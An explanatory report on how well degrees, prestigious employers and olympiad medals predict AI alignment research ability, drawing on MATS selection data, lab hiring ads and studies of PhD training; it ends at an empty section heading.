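# Degrees, elite affiliations and olympiad results as predictors of alignment research ability

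## What are these credentials supposed to predict?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Organisations that train newcomers for it have far more applicants than places. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors in AI alignment, security and governance, received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 round and made 126 offers, or 5.7%, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. It planned for about 120 fellows, in what MATS's *Summer 2026* calls its largest programme to date. Many other fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

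Reviewers would like to judge applicants by their research, but newcomers often have little or none to show. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* records that only about a quarter of the 2026 applicants said they had applied before. MATS (2026) also told candidates that it did not require experience in machine learning, and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. So reviewers turn to credentials, meaning facts they can read off a CV without judging the applicant's work, such as a PhD, a famous university, a job at a well-known company or perhaps an olympiad medal. They use these as proxies for how good the applicant's alignment research will be, which is harder to assess.

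### The abilities behind alignment research

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. An alignment researcher might train models in new ways, or build tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Some of the field is mathematical theory.

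Alignment research ability combines several skills and traits. Technical execution means building and running experiments quickly, without bugs that spoil the result. Mathematical reasoning matters a great deal in theory and less in most experimental projects. Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions and judge which results matter. Ability also includes persistence through months of failed experiments, independence (knowing what to do next without a supervisor), and interest in the problem itself, without which a capable person may soon leave for other work.

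People who hire in the field treat these as separate. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its summary describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Some interviewees complained that a three-month project is too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers at more than ten organisations said they struggled to find people who can lead work on their own and care deeply about AI risk.

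*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* is a post based on interviews with MATS mentors. In the comments, one participant recalled listening for mentors to say that the better fellows were smarter, and rarely hearing it. Mentors talked more about having strong, concrete models of AI safety. Another commenter pointed out that it is awkward to say aloud that the better fellows were smarter, so how rarely mentors said it is only weak evidence that intelligence matters little.

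The MATS interviewees expected demand for junior technical execution to fall within two to five years as AI agents take over implementation, and demand for taste and judgement to rise. If they are right, a credential that mainly shows coding skill will lose value.

Each credential bears on only part of the bundle:

- A PhD could show persistence, since it takes years, and some independence and taste. How much depends on whether the student or the supervisor chose the questions.
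- A prestigious university shows that an admissions office once preferred this person to others, often at about age 18 and mostly on school results. A prestigious employer's hiring process may have tested technical execution more directly.
- A medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shows mathematical reasoning under time pressure, and presumably years of practice. Someone else chose the problems, and every problem has a known solution, so the contest hardly touches taste.
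- A medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), its programming counterpart, shows algorithmic skill and fast, correct code. It has the same gap where taste is concerned.

None of these says much about interest in alignment, unless the degree or the job was in alignment already.

### Selection, training and open doors

Suppose people with PhDs go on to write twice as many alignment papers as people without. Doctoral programmes may have picked people who would have written more papers anyway, or they may have taught their students how to do research. The degree may also have brought well-known co-authors, computing resources, job interviews and the benefit of the doubt. Any of these explanations would produce the same gap in the data, and all three can be true at once. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of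 human performance* that elite schools and universities typically pick the top-performing young people and then intensify their training. Comparing their graduates with everyone else therefore mixes the effects of selection and training.

How much weight a selector should give a credential depends on which explanation is right. If the credential works by selection, an offer of a doctoral place is nearly as informative as the finished degree, and a good test of the same ability could replace both. If it works by training, selectors should look for the skill itself. Someone who left in the fourth year has most of it, and a self-taught applicant who can demonstrate it should be rated no lower than one with the degree. If it works by giving people access to mentors, computing and introductions, it predicts papers and jobs but not better research. A fellowship also provides these things, which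 could remove much of the advantage, so a reviewer who still rewards the credential is mostly giving further help to people who have already had it.

Comparing people who barely won a place with people who barely missed one helps separate selection from other explanations, because the two groups were nearly alike beforehand. Any later gap between them comes mostly from training and from the opportunities the place brought. Separating those two effects requires an outcome that does not depend on reputation, such as work that graders mark without knowing whose it is.

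### Base rate, precision, recall, correlation and AUC

Take an invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would become strong researchers. Two hundred hold some credential.

| | Strong | Not strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Without it | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all applicants who are strong, is 10%. If a reviewer keeps only credential holders, 50 of the 200 remaining applicants are strong, so the filter's precision is 25%. Its recall, the share of all strong applicants who get through, is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Filtering by credential therefore more than doubles the chance of picking a strong applicant, but it also rejects half of the strong applicants.

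In a meta-analysis of Olympic sports that Güllich and colleagues review, 82% of international-level juniors never reached that level as seniors, and 72% of international-level seniors had not reached it as juniors. As a filter, junior success therefore has a precision of 18% and a recall of 28%. An 18% chance of reaching international level is far higher than an ordinary young athlete's chance, which must be far below 1%. Without that base rate, it is easy to misread Güllich and colleagues' summary of such figures, that early and later top performers are nearly 90% different people, as meaning that junior results are almost worthless. The low recall is a more serious problem than the low precision for anyone who would admit only early stars.

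A correlation measures the linear relation between two variables on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In the invented table it is 0.25. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, so even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained.

AUC is how often we would pick the strong applicant from a random pair, one strong and one not, if we chose whoever had the credential and tossed a coin for ties. In the table it is 0.67, where guessing would give 0.5. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports a similar AUC of 0.65. It tested whether applicants whose ordering of AI risks was closer to a reference ordering were more likely to be put on the ranked list of a stream (a mentor or group of mentors who take their own fellows). Streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1%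 of the highest-scoring fifth, so a modest AUC can still mean a fourfold difference. A count of an applicant's previous AI safety activities had an AUC of only 0.53.

### What happens when only the admitted are studied

Nearly all evidence on credentials comes from people who already passed a filter, and this distorts it in two ways.

Range restriction is the simpler one. If eight applicants score 1 to 8 on a test and their later performance is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8 and 7, the correlation is 0.90. Among the top four alone, the correlation drops to 0.60, because the test is still off by one point for each applicant but the scores span half the range. MATS's records show the same pattern. In MATS (2026), an overall application score predicted ranking by a stream with an AUC of 0.82 in the whole pool and 0.68 among applicants who reached the last stage. The higher figure is partly a product of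 the selection process, because most low scorers were never considered by a stream. Research on expertise has had the same problem. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* recounts how some psychologists concluded from studies of experts that cognitive ability plays no role in becoming one, and how critics replied that such samples leave out most of the variation in ability.

Selection bias among the admitted, also called Berkson's paradox, can create a correlation that doesn't exist among applicants. Suppose nine applicants are each scored 1, 2 or 3 on contest skill and on research taste. Every combination occurs once, so the two strengths are unrelated. A programme admits everyone whose total is at least 4, which is six of the nine. An applicant with a contest score of 1 needs a 3 for taste to get in, while an applicant with a contest score of 3 gets in with any taste score. Among the six admitted,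 the two strengths correlate at -0.5.

Suppose further that true research performance equals taste plus half the contest score, so that contest skill really does help.

| Contest score | Average taste, all nine | Average taste, admitted six | Average performance, all nine | Average performance, admitted six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

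Each extra contest point predicts half a point of performance in the full applicant pool, but appears to predict no difference among those admitted. A programme that studied its own fellows would therefore wrongly conclude that contest results are irrelevant to choosing between applicants.

Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, argue that finding no correlation between test scores and later performance among admitted students is evidence that the test predicts something. If the test were useless but admissions still let a high score make up for other weaknesses, high scorers among those admitted should do worse than the rest. They stress that this effect is separate from range restriction and can be strong even where a programme accepts most applicants. The argument holds only if admissions traded one strength against another.

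How much this matters depends on the admission rule. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated 100,000 students with two unrelated traits, a test score and research experience, each correlated at 0.50 with later performance. When the simulated committee predicted performance as accurately as the two traits allowed and admitted the top 23%, the test's correlation with performance fell to 0.22 among the admitted, and the two traits correlated with each other at -0.53. When the committee instead set a separate minimum for each trait, the traits were no longer negatively correlated among the admitted as a whole. When it added the two traits but gave the test double weight, the test's correlation with performance fell to 0.03, while the correlation for experience was still 0.43. So a credential that reviewers overvalue will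 tend to look worthless among the people they admit, which is a reason to give it less weight but not to ignore it.

The same issue affects a current dispute about early achievement. Güllich and colleagues find, in data on 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, that those who reached the highest peak as adults had tended to perform worse when young. They suggest that the path to world-class performance differs from the path to early success. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* argues, from simulations and long-run chess and athletics data, that selecting only top performers can by itself produce such reversals. The preprint's point is more useful to a reviewer, because fellowship applicants are not a sample of world champions, and in the studies of young and sub-elite performers that Güllich and colleagues also review, better early performance generally goes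 with better later performance.

### What can count as success

Nobody can observe research ability directly, so every study settles for some outcome that it can count.

Papers are the obvious choice, but they take time. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* found at least one publication for 26 of 42 fellows in a cohort with about two years to publish, and for 12 of 87 in a cohort with about six months. Counting papers also misses unpublished work inside companies and most advice to governments, and it gives trivial and important papers equal weight. Citation counts partly account for importance, but they take even longer to accumulate and favor papers on popular topics or with famous co-authors.

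Mentor ratings are available sooner and come from someone who watched the work. MATS mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in each cohort. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression lifts every score, but good fellows may really be strong in all four areas. Either way, reviewers cannot use the ratings to work out which credential goes with which ability, and the ratings exist only for people who were admitted.

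A job shows that somebody was willing to pay for the person's work. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. But employers read CVs, so a credential can predict jobs simply because employers like it. Prizes are rare and have a similar problem. Biegert, Kühhirt and Van Lancker (2026) defend their finding that past honours help basketball players win more honours than their play justifies, though critics dispute that this amounts to bias. Scientific prizes could well work the same way.

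These measures agree only weakly. MATS had reviewers score the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme, and *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those scores with the other outcomes. Their correlation with mentor ratings was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and their correlation with later publication was between -0.04 and 0.08. Each cohort had fewer than about 100 fellows, so chance could account for much of the variation between these figures. Even so, a credential that predicts publication may not predict mentor ratings.

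## How much do alignment programmes and AI labs rely on credentials?

Alignment programmes and AI labs formally require few credentials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept equivalent experience in place of any degree mentioned in their recent ads for alignment posts, and neither MATS nor the Anthropic Fellows Program requires a degree. A PhD or a well-known employer can still help, because reviewers have to sort thousands of applications before they can see applicants do research.

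### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's streams used to do most of the reviewing of their own applicants. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the central review that replaced this in the summer 2026 round (cohort 10).

Applicants began with a form about their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The model also rated every applicant for every stream on a four-step scale from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Streams saw these ratings later but made their own decisions, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*.

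In the second stage, MATS used a language model to score each applicant's materials against written rubrics. This stage made the largest cut, removing 1,187 people and leaving 804, of whom 638 had applied to the empirical track. MATS also advanced 14 people it would otherwise have cut, based on their coding test results.

MATS mentors got involved only after that. Applicants chose particular streams, whose mentors read their applications and often set interviews or work tests. The mentors looked more closely at 519 people and ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

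For the empirical track, the score that decided who reached the mentors was a weighted sum:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS based the technical execution score 50% on machine-learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. It multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist who scored 8 out of 10 for research skills, but whose work was distant from alignment, would therefore add 2.4 points to their composite score (0.50 × 8 × 0.60), slightly less than the 2.5 points for someone who scored 5 on directly relevant work (0.50 × 5 × 1.0).

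The formula has no term for a degree, a university or a medal, so a credential can only enter through the scores:

- A PhD would most naturally raise the research score, which has half the weight.
- A job at a well-known technology company could raise the two engineering scores, which together carry 28%.
- An olympiad medal in mathematics would bear mainly on the mathematics score, which carries just 7%.

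How much each credential counts depends on the rubrics and on how the model applies them. A model scoring research skill might credit a thesis for its content or for the university's name on the cover. Policy applicants faced a different rubric, which, according to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, replaced technical execution with analytical communication.

MATS chose these weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* later estimated which weights would best reproduce the streams' choices among 480 empirical applicants who had reached the last stage. The resulting weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the new weights predicted the streams' choices only slightly better than the old ones (an AUC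 of 0.71 against 0.67, with wide and overlapping margins of error). They do suggest that mentors give mathematics more weight than the central formula did. Streams in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, favoured mathematics and research skills, while streams working on oversight and control favoured software engineering and soft skills. A mathematics medal might therefore help more with some mentors than it did in the central score. It is unclear whether mentors choose well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found no feature of the application that strongly predicted fellows' later scores in every cohort.

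MATS has since moved further towards testing applicants directly. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it added a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning to the first form. Empirical applicants who pass that stage take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation before they choose streams. The coding assessment alone takes three to five hours. The summer 2026 round also had coding and research-taste tests, but neither was part of the composite.

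In its public advice, MATS says the strongest candidates are committed to its mission and have a track record of research or relevant competence, and credible references. It counts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence alongside publications. It suggests a master's or PhD in AI safety under a strong supervisor as one of several ways to gain research experience.

### Who applies to MATS

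MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the education level of everyone who completed an application in the last five cohorts it covers:

| Cohort | Completed applications | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| 7 | 878 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
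| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

The doctoral share in MATS's table rose steadily from 20% to 28%, then fell sharply in the last cohort. The bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%. Until the last cohort, the pool was becoming more credentialed. MATS's own summary contradicts the table, because MATS reports that the bachelor's share has grown, the doctoral share has shrunk modestly and the pool is slowly becoming less credentialed.

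The drop in the doctoral share of MATS applicants to 8% in cohort 10 is probably an artefact. The education figures for that cohort add up to only 75%, compared with about 100% for each earlier cohort, so about a quarter of applicants have no recorded education level. Between cohorts 9 and 10, the bachelor's share did not change, the master's share fell by 4 points and the doctoral share fell by 20. Most of the missing quarter could therefore be people whom the earlier forms would have counted as doctoral. If the drop were real, the number of doctoral applicants would have halved, from about 360 to about 180, while total applications rose by 70%. A changed form would explain the figures better. MATS did change how it asked about current enrolment in cohort 10, and a new question about degrees might have missed people who were still working on a PhD. The 8% is therefore not good evidence that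 PhDs have lost interest in alignment or that MATS has stopped attracting them.

These figures describe applicants and not fellows, so they also can't show whether MATS prefers people with doctorates.

### What the labs and fellowships ask for

A degree is one way to qualify for the job Anthropic advertises in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The company tells candidates that they need not have formal education credentials, but further down it requires at least a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. The second line seems to be standard text, since Anthropic uses the same words for another research post.

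According to Anthropic's general careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine-learning experience before they joined, and some employees never went to college. The company advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CVs. The figure for PhDs is hard to interpret without knowing what share of applicants have them. If half do, applicants with PhDs were hired at about the same rate as those without, but if only a tenth do, they were hired at a much higher rate.

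OpenAI's reliance on credentials varies by team. Its job listing *Researcher, Alignment* includes a PhD or equivalent research experience among the signs that a person might thrive in the role, which makes it a preference rather than a requirement. *Researcher, Alignment Science* lists no degree. It gives competitive programming and mathematics contests as examples of a strong record in technical problem solving, but systems work or similarly rigorous engineering and research would count equally.

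Google DeepMind used to have a reputation for caring more about degrees. Some years ago, people elsewhere in the field said that it hired only people with PhDs as research scientists, and that it gave research engineers, who didn't need a PhD, less freedom to lead projects. A DeepMind safety researcher replied that the first claim was basically true, although the formal rule already allowed equivalent practical experience. He disputed the second because he knew of two engineers who were leading safety projects. He thought people with PhDs led more projects because they were usually better at leading research, and that the same pattern would appear at a lab with a single job title.

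The distinction between engineers and scientists has weakened since then. In February 2025 Google DeepMind told applicants to its safety team that engineers did not need a PhD, and that scientists did not need one either if they could demonstrate comparable research skill. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, think of the job as a single role, "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. Google still advertises under both titles, but the scientist title no longer always requires a PhD. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) sets the same minimum degree as two of the company's engineering ads, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026).

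However, candidates for that scientist post must already have worked in a frontier AI research and development environment. Few people can do that without a job at a leading lab, so this is close to requiring a prestigious employer.

Google's ads for more experienced researchers still usually ask for a PhD. Examples include a research post that Google (2026) advertised in June and Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), which is not specifically an alignment job. Google accepts equivalent practical experience for both, but a job board listed the senior post under "Degree Required: PhD", so someone who searched by degree might never learn about the alternative.

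The fellowships are more open to people without credentials. Anthropic tells applicants to its four-month Fellows Program that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials, and that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. MATS accepts people from undergraduates to senior professionals and says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook.

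| Post or programme | Degree | Is there an alternative? | Experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Bachelor's | Yes, equivalent experience | No fixed number of years |
| OpenAI, alignment | PhD, as a preference | Yes, equivalent research experience | No fixed number of years |
| OpenAI, alignment science | None | Not needed | No fixed number of years |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | Bachelor's | Yes, equivalent practical experience | 3 years |
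| Google DeepMind, mitigations engineer | Bachelor's; master's or PhD preferred | Yes, equivalent practical experience | 5 years |
| Google DeepMind, loss-of-control scientist | Bachelor's | Yes, equivalent practical experience | 2 years, and work in a frontier AI environment |
| Google, research post | PhD | Yes, equivalent practical experience | 6 years and a publication |
| Google DeepMind, senior scientist | PhD | Yes, equivalent practical experience | 2 years leading a research agenda |
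| Anthropic, Fellows Program | None | Not needed | None |
| MATS | None | Not needed | Varies by stream |

None of these employers strictly requires a degree. But whoever reads the CV decides what counts as "equivalent experience", so a self-taught applicant, unlike a graduate, has to persuade them that their experience qualifies. Job ads can't show how often such applicants succeed.

### Trusted references count for more

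Employers in the field seem to trust the word of someone they know who has worked with the applicant more than any credential. In 23 interviews in late 2025, MATS found that the dominant signal in hiring was having worked with the person directly or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Employers gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They also need to know the referee's standards. Ordinary academic letters carry little weight because, as the MATS report quotes, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

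MATS presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so there is no count of how many of the 23 people said this. One person did all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since its fellowship produces this kind of reference and the report concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Managers who describe the best evidence they have ever had about a candidate may be thinking of the final decision, which comes after applicants have been screened by CV.

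Organisations' practices are at least consistent with what the managers said. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, runs his own selection process in parallel with the central one. In the summer 2026 round, 14 of his trainees failed the central scoring, but eight still ended up on a stream's ranked list, mostly through Nanda's process. At Anthropic, over 35% of past fellows went on to full-time jobs with the company, whose researchers had supervised them for months. In both cases, people with first-hand knowledge of the work made the decision, though neither case separates the effect of being known from the effect of being trained.

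MATS is trying to make references easier to compare. It asks each applicant for two referees and contacts them only if the application progresses. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it then sends them a form with its own questions instead of requesting the usual letter. Its analysis of the 2026 round also recommends telling stream reviewers when a reference comes from an AI safety organisation.

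Unlike a credential, a reference comes from somebody who has judged the person's work. But an applicant can only get a reference after somebody in the field has given them a chance, and reviewers have to judge everyone else on the application alone.

### Why reviewers fall back on credentials

The most obvious reason to rely on credentials is speed. At 15 minutes for each of 2,203 applications, a single reviewer would need about 550 hours, or nearly 14 working weeks, to get through one MATS round. Fifteen minutes is not enough to judge a thesis or check an experiment, but reading the name of a university takes a second. Language models have made reading applications much faster, and Google tells applicants that it uses AI tools to help assess them. But a model can only score what applicants submit, so if that is mostly a list of degrees and jobs, the score will mostly reflect those.

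Some teams ask for a little more than a CV. Farquhar and Shah's team also screens a short note explaining in plain words why the applicant fits and wants the job, because it is hard to tell from a CV alone whether someone shares the team's mission. Those who pass have a short interview that does not reward practice, then about four more interviews. The engineering interviews allow unlimited help from AI coding agents. The interviews assess much more than credentials, but only applicants who pass the first screen reach them.

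Senior researchers' time is also scarce. The MATS interviewees described organisations that had money to hire but too few people who could supervise, since a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. These organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so one poor choice may use up most of a mentor's places for that round.

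This makes a bad hire much more painful than a missed good one, because the manager has to live with the bad hire for months and will probably never hear about the strong applicant who went elsewhere. The manager therefore cares far more about precision than recall. In the previous section's invented pool, a credential holder had a 25% chance of being strong and anyone else about 6%, so someone with one place to fill and no other information should pick a credential holder. The argument weakens once better information is reasonably easy to get. Some of the MATS interviewees proposed four-week work trials for this reason. They expected to be able to screen four or five times as many people this way, but to lose the research that a longer fellowship would produce.

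Programmes may also favour credentials because they make a selection easier to defend. Few funders will blame the selector if a fellow with a doctorate from a famous university produces nothing, but the same failure by a college dropout looks foreseeable. This motive is plausible because MATS and many similar programmes depend on philanthropic money, but it is inferred from incentives, and the MATS interview report does not mention it.

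Immigration law can require a credential even if the employer does not. This matters in alignment research, where MATS reports that roughly half of its fellows are international. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it cannot secure them for every role and candidate.

The H-1B, the usual US work visa for graduate jobs, covers occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field, and the worker must have that degree or its equivalent. Officials have long counted three years of relevant work as one missing year of college, which rules out most self-taught people in their early twenties. The O-1A visa requires no degree, but applicants must show "extraordinary ability" through either a major international award or at least three kinds of evidence from a list that includes lesser prizes, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and high pay.

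Britain's rules are more mixed. Its Skilled Worker visa depends on the job's skill level and salary and does not require a degree. The Global Talent visa requires either an eligible prize or an endorsement from an approved body. The High Potential Individual visa relies most on degrees, because it admits only recent graduates of foreign universities on a government list based on global rankings.

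Because of rules like these, a degree or prize can predict who gets a research job in San Francisco or London even among people who would do the job equally well.

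## Does a PhD predict research output?

A PhD probably predicts research output, but only modestly, and part of the link may exist because doctoral programmes admit people who were already good at research. The most useful studies follow South African academics, Japanese inventors and employees in ordinary jobs. None compares alignment researchers with and without PhDs.

### What a finished PhD shows

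To get a PhD, a student normally has to add something new to a field. This takes several years, and because nobody knows the answer in advance, most students see an experiment fail or a proof fall apart and have to recover before they can finish. A supervisor criticises their work along the way, and examiners who know the field read the thesis and can reject it. Few other lines on a CV have been checked this thoroughly. Four years as a research engineer at a technology company could mean four years of excellent work, but a reader can't tell from the CV whether the projects succeeded or whether anyone competent looked at them.

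Examiners don't always set a very high bar, though. Research Professional News reports that researchers at Stellenbosch and Rhodes universities could link fewer than half of 14,000 South African doctoral theses from 2005 to 2015 to a publication by 2017. The latest theses had only two years to lead to one, and some good work never becomes an article. Still, a reviewer should probably ask why someone with a PhD has no papers.

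A PhD is weaker evidence that someone can choose a good problem, because the supervisor's grant often fixes the topic before the student arrives. It is also weak evidence of speed, because its length depends heavily on the country, the funding and the teaching load, and a student can spend a year on an experiment that a fellow on a three-month project would have to finish in weeks. Unless the thesis was about alignment, a PhD is no evidence that the person can tell which alignment results matter.

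### Training or selection?

South African records are unusually useful for separating the effects of what doctoral programmes teach from the effects of whom they admit. The National Research Foundation, a state funder, rates researchers who want to be eligible for its grants. Each applicant submits a full CV, about six outside experts review the work, and a committee awards an A, B or C or turns the applicant down. Barnard, Cowan and Müller (2016), in *On the value of foreign PhDs in the developing world*, analysed 2,432 of these decisions, covering 1,189 senior researchers. All had taken a master's degree in South Africa, and 155 had then gone abroad for a PhD.

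South African students must finish a master's before they start a PhD, so the records contain some evidence of ability from before the doctoral training began. Barnard and colleagues used it in three steps:

1. They estimated each person's ability at the end of the master's from the university that granted it, whether it came with distinction, and the student's age.
2. They estimated how strongly ability influenced which of six groups of universities the student went to for the PhD.
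3. They treated each later rating as the sum of ability and a contribution from the PhD university, which they called training, after allowing for experience, field, race and gender.

They could then ask two hypothetical questions. How would a randomly chosen student do after a PhD at each kind of university? And how would each university's actual students do if they had all received average training? These are the resulting chances of an A or B rating, leaving out two middling groups of South African universities:

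| PhD from | Random student, this university's training | This university's students, average training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest South African group | 19% | 18% |
| Top two South African universities | 29% | 27% |
| Foreign university outside the world's top 30 | 26% | 26% |
| Foreign university in the world's top 30 | 30% | 34% |

Barnard and colleagues estimated that training and selection both matter, and described the two effects as roughly equal. In a later version by the same team, Müller, Cowan and Barnard (2018) concluded that selection explained careers better than training did. Nearly all of the best foreign universities' advantage over the best South African ones seems to come from selection.

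All 1,189 researchers had PhDs, so the results concern where people trained and give no estimate of what a PhD adds over having none. This seriously limits how useful the results are for choosing alignment researchers.

The estimated split between training and selection also depends on how well the model measures ability. About half the sample had a master's distinction, so it is a crude measure, and any ability it misses can be counted as an effect of training. When Barnard and colleagues gave ability more weight, the model fitted the ratings better and its estimates moved towards ability explaining everything. When they removed the measures of ability, the estimates attributed everything to training. The broad finding that selection matters a great deal is therefore more reliable than any exact split.

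"Training" in this model also includes whatever else came with the PhD, such as useful contacts. The reviewers saw full CVs, so a famous university could have raised a rating directly. The data also leave out South Africans who went abroad and stayed, who may well have been better or worse researchers than those who returned. Only 45 of the researchers in the data had a PhD from a top-30 foreign university.

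Japanese data come closer to comparing people with and without graduate degrees. In *How does Graduate Education Affect Inventive Performance?*, Onishi and Nagaoka (2018) studied 2,308 inventors, using recessions as a kind of natural experiment. More students stay on for a graduate degree when jobs are scarce, but a student's talent shouldn't depend on whether they turned 21 in a bad year for graduates in their subject. So if a bad year leads to more graduate degrees and later to more patents, the extra education is a plausible cause.

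Onishi and Nagaoka found that graduate education increased both the number of patent applications and a count weighted by later citations. Companies might hire only the best graduates in a recession, which would make inventors from bad years look better for a reason other than graduate education. But inventors with only a bachelor's degree did no better if they had graduated in a bad year, and the number of people who became inventors did not depend on graduate unemployment.

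The estimated effect was slightly larger than the raw difference between inventors with and without graduate degrees. It should have been smaller if graduate schools had attracted the better students. Onishi and Nagaoka suggest that large Japanese companies hired many of the best students straight after their first degree and gave them better budgets and equipment than universities could, so somewhat weaker students went on to graduate school. The same could happen in alignment if leading AI labs hire strong people before they start or finish a PhD.

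This is mostly evidence about master's degrees, because 44% of the inventors had a master's as their highest degree and only 9% had a PhD. The estimate also applies only to people who went to graduate school because the job market was bad, and patents are quite different from alignment papers. Onishi and Nagaoka (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Graduate education and long‐term inventive performance*.

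Japan also grants PhDs to people who submit a dissertation without attending a doctoral programme, and companies often encourage good young researchers to do this using work from their jobs. Onishi and Nagaoka (2012), in *Life-cycle Productivity of Industrial Inventors*, found that these people patented about as much over their careers as inventors with ordinary PhDs. Attending a doctoral programme may therefore add little for someone who already does research in a good company. But the companies presumably chose whom to encourage, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start.

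### Education level and job performance

Psychologists who study hiring have much more data, but on the cruder question of whether people with more education do their jobs better. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) drew on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and put the correlation between years of education and job performance at 0.10. This corresponds to 1% of the variation in performance. Tests of general mental ability had a correlation of 0.51 with job performance, and adding years of education raised this only to 0.52.

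Schmidt and Hunter point out that the 0.10 describes differences among people who apply for the same job, and that education strongly affects which jobs people can get. The figure therefore doesn't show that education is useless. Their example is a semi-skilled manual job whose applicants have between 9 and 12 years of schooling. Choosing between a new graduate and someone with a PhD for a research post is a very different case.

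Their comparison of two ways to score an applicant's history may be more useful. When employers gave fixed points for each year of schooling and experience, the scores correlated at 0.11 with later performance. When employers scored applicants' descriptions of relevant past achievements, the correlation was 0.45. This suggests asking applicants with a PhD what they did during it, rather than awarding points for the degree.

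According to the blog post *Does education level matter?* (2009), Ng and Feldman (2009) looked at nearly 300 studies and found that education level correlated at only 0.09 with supervisors' ratings, but at 0.24 with objective measures of performance and 0.25 with ratings of creativity. Ng and Feldman thought these correlations were strong enough to justify using education to screen applicants. The blogger thought employers still had no good evidence for doing so.

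For research jobs, the figures for creativity and objective performance are probably more relevant than the one for supervisors' ratings, and a correlation of 0.25 is stronger than it sounds. The invented pool of 1,000 applicants in the first section had the same correlation, and its credential holders were four times as likely as the others to be strong. But 0.25 is not an estimate for PhDs in alignment, because most of the jobs Ng and Feldman covered were unrelated to research and they did not analyse the type of degree.

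Sackett and colleagues (2022) later argued that researchers had been correcting their correlations upward by too much, and SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* says that structured interviews may now rank above tests of cognitive ability. (SIOP is a professional society for psychologists who study work.) Smaller corrections are unlikely to help the case for education, since they lower correlations and Schmidt and Hunter's figure for education was already only 0.10.

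### The argument over PhDs in alignment

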